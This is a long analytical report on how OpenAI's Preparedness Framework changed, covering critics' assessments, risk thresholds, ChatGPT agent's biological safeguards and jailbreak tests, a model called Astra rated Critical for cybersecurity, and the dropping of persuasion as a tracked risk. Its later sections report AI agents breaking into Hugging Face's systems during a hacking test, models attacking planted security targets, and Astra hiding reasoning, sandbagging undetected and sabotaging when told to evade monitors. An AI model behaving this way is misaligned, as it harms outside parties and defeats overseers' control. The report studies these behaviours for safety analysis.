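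Critics were kinder to this clause than to most of the document. Stein-Perlman approved of it, although he did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals. He thought a promise to say so publicly and provide evidence was better than nothing, and that the clause might make it easier for the company to admit to inadequate safeguards. Mowshowitz liked that OpenAI would have to draw attention to another company's recklessness, but he wanted it to name the company. He also saw a gap in the third condition, because two companies could each claim to be the more careful one. He proposed requiring that OpenAI's model be no more capable than the rival's and that OpenAI have all of the rival's protections and more, with a trusted outsider to check.

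The third condition limits a race to the bottom but would not prevent one. If a rival's protections are very weak, OpenAI can relax its own a lot and still have stronger ones than the rival. The first condition is the main restraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Rivals can also affect a release in a less conspicuous way. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models and the protections on them. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this step publicly. If a dangerous model were already widely available, the SAG could conclude in its ordinary review that weaker safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI might never need the marginal-risk clause.

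### How far the new rule binds OpenAI

The most systematic criticism came five months after the change. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied affordance theory, which studies what an object allows or pushes its users to do. They classified each provision by how strongly it steers the chief executive, the SAG and the board's safety committee. A provision can demand, request, encourage or allow an action, or refuse it outright, and only demands and refusals cannot be bypassed.

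One analysis of the April 2025 framework found that it does not require any risk evaluation or protection. On this reading, the framework requests that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommend safeguards at the High and Critical levels, but allows the chief executive to reject the recommendations. It also encourages the release of models with Medium capability, because it no longer has a level at which OpenAI would consider safeguards for them. The analysis calls for a lower threshold for protective measures.

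Coggins and colleagues' point about Medium is correct, but it does not show that OpenAI loosened its rules. Their example of a released Medium model is o1, which OpenAI released under the 2023 version, and that version also required no extra safeguards for Medium models. They examined only the April 2025 text, so they did not compare the two versions. Their finding that the framework contains no demands is not specific to this revision either. They base it partly on the observation that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of every voluntary company policy.

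Their stronger argument is that release at High depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the people who judge this work for the company that wants to release the model. Stein-Perlman made the same objection in more detail. He thought most of the proposed safeguards against misuse were reasonable, but he could not tell what level of assurance would be enough. As he noted, sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous ability at any level, so the standard does not rule anything out.

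The 2023 rule depended on judgement as well, since the SAG chose the ratings and OpenAI kept most of its indicator thresholds secret. But a Medium rating was at least a claim about what the model could do for an attacker with its safeguards in place, which an outside biologist could dispute. A finding that the risk is sufficiently small is harder to dispute without the internal report.

Even so, Stein-Perlman thought the new version explained more clearly how capability tests and safeguards fit together, and that it removed the old version's confusion over misuse. Mowshowitz called the change a "rather large retreat" on OpenAI's commitments, because under the 2023 version the company might have had to remove dangerous abilities from a model before releasing it. Yet he concluded that the two rules were much the same in practice, because each requires safeguards that reduce the danger from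 a High model to roughly Medium. His main doubt was whether ordinary safeguards could do that for a model well above the threshold.

OpenAI seems to have dropped a simple limit that was based on a bad test and that it had never had to apply. In its place, it adopted a better method of gathering evidence but a vaguer standard for judging that evidence. How strict the new rule is depends on how the company applies it, and the first case came three months later.

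### The first use: ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for a user. It combines the web research of Deep Research with the ability to operate a browser and run code. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk.

In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published on 17 July 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had decided to "treat" the launch as High in biology and chemistry. It did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the threshold for High. OpenAI acted as a precaution because its earlier models had already been close to this threshold, and a series of small improvements could take a model past it even if no single improvement looked decisive.

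The test results fit that description. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It beat them on the questions about faulty laboratory protocols but remained below the median expert. Its advantage was clearest on tasks that required searching through many sources. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depend on finding obscure publications, and it answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven biosecurity experts who tried a helpful-only version thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

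The new rule may have made this precaution easier to take. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have had to show that a model rated High was back at Medium with safeguards in place, using a method it no longer believed in. The April 2025 version let it launch a High model after adding more safeguards, many of which it had been preparing for over a year.

The card includes a public summary of OpenAI's Safeguards Report. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast monitor checks every conversation and passes anything about biology to a second monitor, a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also bans users who seek dangerous information and pays selected researchers to find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat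 the protections across many questions.

| What OpenAI or its partners tested | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals, against hard prompts from testers with biosafety-related PhDs | Safe answer 87.9% of the time |
| The first monitor, on a sample resembling normal traffic | Caught 96% of biology content |
| The second monitor, on deliberately difficult examples | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |
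| Attacks by 16 experts on an early version of the whole system | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
| Attacks by the UK AI Security Institute, over four rounds | Seven universal attacks that worked on early versions |
| Forty hours of attacks by the research group FAR.AI | Three partial weaknesses, each of which defeated some layers but not all |

This is far more informative than a score of 0% because it shows how often each layer fails under attack, and it gave OpenAI specific faults to repair. The company reported that it had patched all seven of the UK institute's attacks and had either fixed the 16 worst expert submissions or decided on review that the content was permissible. But it did not publish how often a dangerous answer gets past all the layers together. When it published the card, it also had not yet sent the UK institute the updated system for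 further testing.

The weakest evidence comes from the test with novices. OpenAI hired people with scientific backgrounds outside biology and gave them hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax or the poison abrin, once with ordinary internet access and once with the protected ChatGPT agent as well. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it, while the average on anthrax was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, and the results make one unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

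The quizzes also lasted only an hour, which is hardly long enough to show that users could not gather dangerous knowledge gradually, by asking for a little more each time. OpenAI cited them as its reason for thinking this, even though under its own threat model an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months.

OpenAI acknowledged that somebody might find a new universal jailbreak after the launch. It judged the risk "sufficiently minimized" because such a jailbreak would be hard to discover, users who tried might lose their accounts, and the company expected to learn of any public jailbreak and respond quickly. This was the first indication of what the phrase means in practice. OpenAI supported its judgment with reasons and some evidence, but set no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

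The old Medium level also reappeared in OpenAI's safeguards, which were built around two routes to harm. In the first, which corresponds to the High threshold, a novice uses the model to create a known biological threat. In the second, which outside specialists had raised, an expert uses the model to create, modify or release one. Helping experts with known threats was almost exactly the 2023 definition of Medium for CBRN. OpenAI now considered this help serious enough to guard against before launch, but the framework requires such protection only once a model has reached High for another reason.

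OpenAI soon made the same precautionary decision for GPT-5. In that model's card, it treated the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High for biology and chemistry, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". By 2026 the precaution had become a general practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that OpenAI had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In August 2026, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT for all users, including those who pay nothing, it treated both new models as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity.

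## How the High and Critical thresholds were reworded

In April 2025, OpenAI kept the names of its top two levels, High and Critical, but rewrote their definitions. Some thresholds became easier to reach and others harder, so the effect on a rating depends on the area. ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for biology, but by then High had a different definition from the one used for Deep Research five months earlier.

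In 2023, OpenAI described its scale loosely. Low meant that an area was not yet a significant problem, and Critical was "the maximal level of concern". In April 2025, OpenAI kept only High and Critical and gave each a general definition. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". These definitions account for several of the detailed changes to the thresholds.

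| Threshold | 2023 version | April 2025 version | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Helps someone with basic training create a CBRN threat, or enables an expert to develop a novel one | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Higher for novel threats, slightly lower for known ones |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, helps anyone create a known one, or completes the whole production cycle by itself | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle for a biological one | Higher |
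| Cybersecurity, High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Mostly lower, but vaguer |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software projects, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | Does the same in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | Lower |
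| Autonomy (now AI self-improvement), High | Does open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Not directly comparable |
| Autonomy (now AI self-improvement), Critical | Survives and replicates in the wild, copies itself out of the company, or does AI research fully autonomously | Fully automates AI research, shown by superhuman ability or by progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Higher |

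### Biology and chemistry

A model is rated Critical if it can help an expert develop a novel threat that is highly dangerous, comparable to the most serious class of biological agents listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Helping an expert develop a weaker novel threat is no longer enough for a High rating.

The change removes an early warning. OpenAI had placed the ability to create weak novel threats at High because it saw this as a leading indicator of the ability to create catastrophic ones, for which vaccines and other defences might not exist. Mowshowitz had argued in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* (2023) that a model that could create one novel threat in a test could probably create a much worse one with a dedicated expert. If he was right, the old High threshold would not have given much warning.

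Mowshowitz had a similar objection to the old distinction between helping people with basic training (High) and helping anyone at all (Critical). He guessed that a few billion people could learn the relevant introductory material in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook. OpenAI has since dropped the "anyone" route to Critical. In 2025, he wrote that the biology and chemistry thresholds had been "strengthened" and made more sense. They are tidier, but a model now has fewer ways to reach either level, so "strengthened" seems too favorable a description.

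For novices, the most useful change is the fixed baseline of tools available in 2021. The 2023 version compared a model's help with "existing resources", which by 2025 included other AI models. Suppose 2% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, 8% with the AI models already on sale, and 10% with a new one. The new model looks almost harmless if it is compared with the models on sale, because it adds only two percentage points, but it adds eight over the 2021 tools. A fixed baseline stops a company from approaching a dangerous level through a series of seemingly small steps.

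Neither version specifies how many novices a model has to help. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the new threshold could refer to 0.01% of them or to all of them. He was still fairly relaxed about this area, because a company can withdraw a model it offers online, and he expected small-scale misuse to be discovered before anything larger happened.

OpenAI also narrowed the last criterion for Critical. The 2023 version covered a model that could fully produce any regulated or novel CBRN threat when connected to laboratory equipment. The April 2025 version covers only biological threats, so a model that could make a chemical weapon by itself would no longer be Critical on that ground. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and uses them as indicators for the whole category.

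None of this would have changed the ratings of o1 or Deep Research, since neither had reached High by the route that OpenAI removed.

### Cybersecurity

An exploit uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its owner does not want. For High, the 2023 version focused on valuable exploits against hardened (well-defended) targets. OpenAI's example was an exploit that takes over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. OpenAI excluded weaker exploits that attackers could already buy cheaply, because a model that produced more of those would not remove a real obstacle.

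The April 2025 version puts more weight on the number of attacks. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by carrying out whole attacks automatically on targets that are "reasonably hardened", or by finding and using "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities without a person's help. The vulnerability requirement is lower than before, because an ordinary flaw in common office software could be operationally relevant without being worth much to an exploit broker. But the new definition no longer mentions a plan supplied by a human, which may raise the bar, since a model might now have to do its own planning.

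Stein-Perlman found the High threshold vague and disliked its emphasis on automation. AI could make human hackers far more effective long before it could replace them, which he thought would also be frightening. The old Medium level, which was about saving operators time, covered this case, but OpenAI abolished it. The High definition leaves some room for a more cautious reading because it introduces its two examples with "including by". OpenAI could find that a model had removed a bottleneck merely by helping people, although the definition doesn't require it to.

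OpenAI changed the scope of the first condition for Critical. The 2023 version required a model to find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity "across all software projects", which, taken literally, might be impossible for any system. The April 2025 version requires it to do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Any model that met the old condition would also meet the new one, so the change lowers the threshold. Under the second condition, which OpenAI left unchanged, a model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

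Mowshowitz had suggested almost exactly this change in 2023, replacing "all software projects" with a majority or a substantial percentage of them. Yet in 2025 he described the cybersecurity thresholds as "reworded but essentially unchanged". Stein-Perlman still thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Both seem to have underestimated the effect of the new wording, which probably determined the outcome of the first case.

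Mowshowitz also worried about how quickly a model might go from High to Critical. Either of the old conditions was enough for a High rating, and he had noticed that a model meeting both would be most of the way to Critical. Later events supported his concern. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it could no longer rule out that another was Critical.

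### AI self-improvement

Under the 2023 framework, a model reached the High threshold for autonomy if it could do open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase. The April 2025 threshold is instead based on how much a model helps researchers. The model's impact must be "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

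A model that occasionally completed an open-ended research task, but was too unreliable for daily use, might have met the old threshold but not the new one. A very good coding tool could meet only the new threshold if it sped up every researcher but never completed a research project by itself.

Mowshowitz also noticed that giving people as much help as an assistant would is easier than doing the assistant's whole job, and he thought a percentage increase in research speed would have been a more natural measure. He guessed that giving everyone a strong assistant might speed up research by 50% to 100%. He questioned using 2024 as the baseline, because against a 2021 baseline OpenAI would already have been very close to the threshold in April 2025. Stein-Perlman was content with the threshold's level and thought models below it were not frightening in this area.

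As in biology, a fixed starting year prevents OpenAI from judging the next model against researchers who already rely on AI. But it is hard to test how much a model will help hundreds of researchers before they use it, because that depends on how they work. A benchmark can only show whether the model solves a given coding problem.

The bar for Critical rose much more clearly. In 2023, a model qualified if it could do any of the following:

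- survive and replicate in the wild, profitably and with minimal human instruction;
- copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the company's security;
- conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a result.

The first two are no longer part of this threshold, although a model able to break out of OpenAI's systems could still count as dangerous under cybersecurity. OpenAI moved replication to a Research Category, which has no High or Critical level. For the third, the threshold now requires recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as fully automated AI research and development. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

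OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and at five times the normal speed that step would take four weeks. At normal speed it would take about 20 weeks, close to the 19 weeks between o1's general release and o3's release.

Mowshowitz calculated that if "several months" means three, a company would pass through three generations of models before it could confirm that it had met the lagging indicator. He thought the true number would be at least four, since each new model could speed up work on the next, and argued that by then it would be far too late to respond. He had been told that the indicator was only a secondary backstop. That is a fair defence if the leading indicator works, but "superhuman" is also a high standard, and OpenAI did not specify a test for it. Mowshowitz considered each of the three old conditions an emergency, though all of them fell well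 short of a superhuman researcher.

OpenAI has not yet had to settle this argument in public. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, includes tests for both High and Critical biological abilities, but only for High in self-improvement. That suggests OpenAI was still asking whether its models had reached the lower threshold there.

### Astra meets the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after evaluations over the previous few days showed a large advance in coding and hacking. On 1 September, after further testing, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

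Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen published solutions, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

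Tests that start from known flaws provide little evidence about whether a model can find unknown ones, so the assessments led by human experts are more relevant. In those, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control.

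This fits the April 2025 wording reasonably well, but not perfectly. OpenAI's announcement describes attacks on one browser and one operating system in detail, and two systems may not count as "many". The threshold also requires a model to work "without human intervention", while OpenAI wrote that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim. If OpenAI stretched the definition, the result was a more cautious rating.

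Under the 2023 wording, the same evidence would have fallen well short of "all software projects". Astra might still have qualified under the condition OpenAI left unchanged, since its attack on the browser involved a lot of independent planning. But OpenAI's summary of the finding closely follows the rewritten condition. Without the April 2025 change, OpenAI could have defended a rating of High.

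### What the rules required and what OpenAI did

The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not stop it entirely. Some of the delay began before the company was concerned about the threshold. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

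After that incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of the training for Astra. On 7 August it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of these tasks were still on hold, as was its largest planned training run. Smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

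Whether this counts as the required halt depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI could argue that the duty began only with the formal finding on 1 September, when it already had the new safeguards in place. But it had treated earlier models as over a threshold whenever it could not rule that out, and on 7 August it said it could not rule that out for Astra. Its better defence is that the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Since OpenAI decides what is adequate, it could set stricter requirements and let work resume wherever they were met. That is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it makes the promise to "halt further development" much weaker than it sounds.

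OpenAI cut risky work off from the internet and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). If the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

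Mowshowitz had warned in both of his reviews that companies need to pause before a model reaches Critical. A company that waits for the finding has already built the dangerous model and has to store it. OpenAI tightened its security for Astra before the finding was final, but after evaluations had shown that the model might already have reached Critical.

### Release at Critical

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical. The old rule would have required the company to lower the post-mitigation rating by two levels before release. The new rule required it to judge its safeguards sufficient, as it would for a High model.

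OpenAI based that judgment on several layers of protection. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems are meant to catch what the model lets through, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

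OpenAI also tested whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to break into them in 56% of the tests, while Astra did not try in any.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. Still, the monitors are meant to catch alignment failures, and they are less dependable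 when a model can hide its reasoning.

Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that he knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical abilities. OpenAI's tests mainly show improvement over an earlier model, so they don't refute his claim.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, so it rated and released Astra under rules it had already decided to replace. It had expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but had not done so.

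OpenAI said it needed to go beyond the current framework and bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training as well as release. The Hugging Face incident had exposed this gap, because the agents did their damage during an internal test, while most of the April 2025 rules for a High model apply when OpenAI releases it. OpenAI rewrote much of the framework in 2025, although one of the two conditions for Critical cybersecurity is word for word from 2023. Constantin overlooked the extent of these changes in reporting that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

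OpenAI has since published parts of a replacement. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation. OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It also disclosed that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

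OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework as of early December 2026. The GPT-6.2 card still uses the three Tracked Categories and the High and Critical levels from the April 2025 version.

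## Why persuasion stopped being a tracked category

In April 2025, OpenAI reworded its thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but removed those for persuasion. It had previously rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Deep Research as Medium. OpenAI evaluated o3 under the new version, so o3 has no persuasion rating.

### The four levels

In the 2023 version, OpenAI counted persuasion through both fixed text and conversation, and described the levels mostly by comparison with human persuaders.

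| Level | How persuasive the model is | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
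| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The scale reflected cost as well as skill. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as making a polished podcast or having a campaigner talk to people one to one. OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce any content up to its level on the scale for almost nothing. A Medium model might write no better than an ordinary columnist, but a campaign could use it to produce as many columns as it wanted.

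The step from Medium to High was very large. OpenAI did not specify who would count as a country-wide change agent, or how to test whether a model was as persuasive as one.

The 2023 Preparedness Framework suggested some tests for Medium in its sample Scorecard. Testers could compare how far articles by models and by people changed readers' political views, or whether a digital "friend" influenced someone more than a human friend did. They could also check whether a model could get employees to enter their passwords on a fake website, or talk OpenAI's staff into copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Almost all of these tests measured what real people believed or did, unlike most of the tests OpenAI later reported for o1 and Deep Research.

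### ChangeMyView

The main test with human judges came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One of OpenAI's examples is the view that guests should take their shoes off by default.

OpenAI collected posts from the forum and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators graded the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these grades to calculate the probability that a random model reply would be rated above a random human one. This probability was roughly 80–90% for GPT-4o, o1 and Deep Research. OpenAI described this as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans, and would have regarded a score above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

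This result is impressive, particularly because OpenAI chose human replies that were already persuasive. But the evaluators judged how persuasive an argument seemed, and people often admire an argument without changing their minds. OpenAI did not measure whether the arguments changed the evaluators' minds or would have changed the original poster's.

The score also doesn't reflect how far apart the grades are. If every human reply got a 3 and every model reply got a 4, the model would score 100%, the same as if the grades were 1 and 5.

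Sherwood News also objected that Reddit is not very representative, citing a 2016 Pew survey in which 71% of Reddit's users were male and most were white and under 29. This mainly affects the choice of topics and the human replies, since OpenAI did not say that its evaluators were Reddit users.

For the ratings, the most serious limitation of the ChangeMyView test was that it could not separate Medium from High. A model at the 85th percentile already writes better than the "typical" author in the definition of Medium. But even a model that beat every comment on the forum would only have shown that it could write excellent Reddit comments, not that it could swing an election.

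In OpenAI's second test of o1 with human judges, people compared two short political messages from different models, both arguing for the same side, and chose the one they would find more persuasive on social media. The pre-mitigation o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with the latest GPT-4o, so it was slightly less persuasive than the older model. The released o1 refused to write the messages. The test could rank models but couldn't show whether their messages persuaded anyone, because two equally unpersuasive messages would also have split the votes about evenly. OpenAI did not include it among the persuasion tests for Deep Research.

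### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

The other two tests involve no people. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to talk GPT-4o into making a payment. OpenAI tells GPT-4o that it has just received $100 and should use the money rationally. Each model plays the con artist in 1,000 conversations.

The released o1 got a payment in 27% of conversations, and OpenAI reported 36% for Deep Research. These rates overstate the models' success because they count any payment, however small. In total, o1 extracted only 4% of the available money, or $4,000 out of $100,000, which is about $15 per successful conversation.

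In MakeMeSay, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without GPT-4o becoming suspicious. The model loses if GPT-4o never says the word or can identify it as the codeword when asked at the end. Deep Research won 24% of its games, fewer than GPT-4o did in the same role, while o3-mini won 62%.

That result undermines OpenAI's earlier interpretation of the game. The o1 models had beaten GPT-4o by about 20 percentage points, and OpenAI had written that success seemed to correlate with a model's intelligence. Deep Research was stronger than o3-mini on most of the hacking and coding tests but did much worse at this game. The game may reward a light conversational style that a model trained to write long research reports lacks.

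GPT-4.5 did better than any of these models. Two days after the Deep Research card appeared, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 had received payments in 57% of its MakeMePay conversations and won 72% of its MakeMeSay games. Part of its method in MakeMePay was to ask for only two or three dollars, which helped its score but would bring in little money in a real scam.

Neither game shows how a person would respond. GPT-4o had no real money to lose, and it may be more or less gullible than a human target. Each game also lasts for a single conversation, whereas a fraudster may spend weeks winning someone's trust. The games were useful to OpenAI because they were cheap to repeat and models would play them without refusing.

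### The rating for Deep Research

Deep Research matched o1 on ChangeMyView, scored higher than o1 on MakeMePay, and scored far below o3-mini on MakeMeSay. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated all three models Medium.

In explaining the rating, OpenAI acknowledged that Deep Research wrote "impressive structured arguments". But it argued that the model was slow and expensive to run, that users could make only a limited number of requests, and that someone planning a mass campaign would probably want a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. These are sensible points about the product, but they have little to do with how persuasive the model was. OpenAI could also have removed the limits on requests at any time.

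OpenAI also wrote in the card that it was "actively working to reconsider" its approach to persuasion. It said the real risk depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations it had found on its own platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance, neither of which its three tests covered.

A reader in February 2025 might have expected better tests to follow. Seven weeks later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

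### Severe harm and the five criteria

OpenAI explained the change in a single sentence of the April 2025 version, writing that the framework focuses on risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not specify which criteria they failed.

That definition had become stricter about harm to people. The 2023 version covered "the severe harm or death of many individuals", while the new one requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The economic threshold stayed the same. A stolen election might not kill or injure anyone, so it is hard to fit into the new definition. It did not fit the old one well either, but OpenAI had tracked persuasion anyway, so the larger change in 2025 was that OpenAI applied its definition strictly.

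An area must also meet all five criteria before OpenAI will track it. Of the judgments in this table, only the failure on severity has much support in OpenAI's explanation, and the others are inferences.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Probably, at the old Critical level |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Probably not with OpenAI's tests |
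| Severe | A plausible threat that would cause severe harm as defined | OpenAI implies that it does not |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost | Not clearly at Medium, but probably at High and Critical |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Disputed |

**Plausible.** It is easy to see how a model rated Critical for persuasion could cause a disaster. It might persuade an official to reveal military secrets, or a laboratory to approve a dangerous experiment. In one of OpenAI's sample tests from 2023, a model submitted subtly dangerous research proposals to a biology laboratory. It is much less clear how a model rated Medium could cause thousands of deaths.

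OpenAI's own criticism of its tests suggests that persuasion fails the "measurable" criterion. But that would not explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework altogether instead of moving it to the Research Categories, which the April 2025 version has for areas that need more work before OpenAI can measure them rigorously. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological threats there, partly because it cannot study nuclear weapons fully without classified information.

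The severity requirement is the most likely reason persuasion did not become a Research Category. A Research Category must still have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI seems to have decided that persuasion does not, at least as a category of its own. But deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), which OpenAI counted as part of persuasion in 2023, now appear in the definitions of Research Categories.

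Propaganda and fraud are much older than AI, so a model rated Medium adds little that is new in kind. But the "net new" criterion also covers outcomes that were previously impossible at the same scale, at the same cost or for the same attacker. That is very close to OpenAI's original reason for tracking persuasion. A tool that gave every small extremist group its own country-wide change agent would surely be new.

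Persuasion may not meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion because it usually works slowly and people can sometimes correct false beliefs. Mowshowitz thought this was the only technical ground for excluding it. He seems to have overlooked that OpenAI's explanation refers directly to severe harm, but his objection to the criterion is still good. People who have been persuaded of something usually don't want a remedy. Some of the consequences may also be permanent even if the beliefs are not. For example, voters who discover a deception after an election may have to live with the result for years.

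### Where OpenAI moved the work

OpenAI now deals with persuasion mainly through rules for its users and models. Its Model Spec, a public document on how the models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations and other misuse. OpenAI also said it would continue to study its models' persuasive and "relational" abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being.

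Unlike the old tests, investigations can show how people use a model over weeks or months. This makes them better for detecting repeated exposure or emotional reliance than a short game between two models. But they start after release and can cover only what happens on OpenAI's own platform.

Usage policies also don't protect against theft, because someone who stole a model could ignore them. Under the 2023 version, a High rating for persuasion would have required OpenAI to secure the model against theft by relevant actors, and the framework's worked example mentioned foreign disinformation groups. OpenAI may still protect a highly persuasive model for other reasons, but the model's persuasive ability no longer triggers any requirement under the framework.

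OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. One is human agency, under which models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new document, so the Model Spec partly describes what the company hopes to achieve.

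### The argument over the removal

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions the day after the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated media, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous to, for example, children or people living under authoritarian governments.

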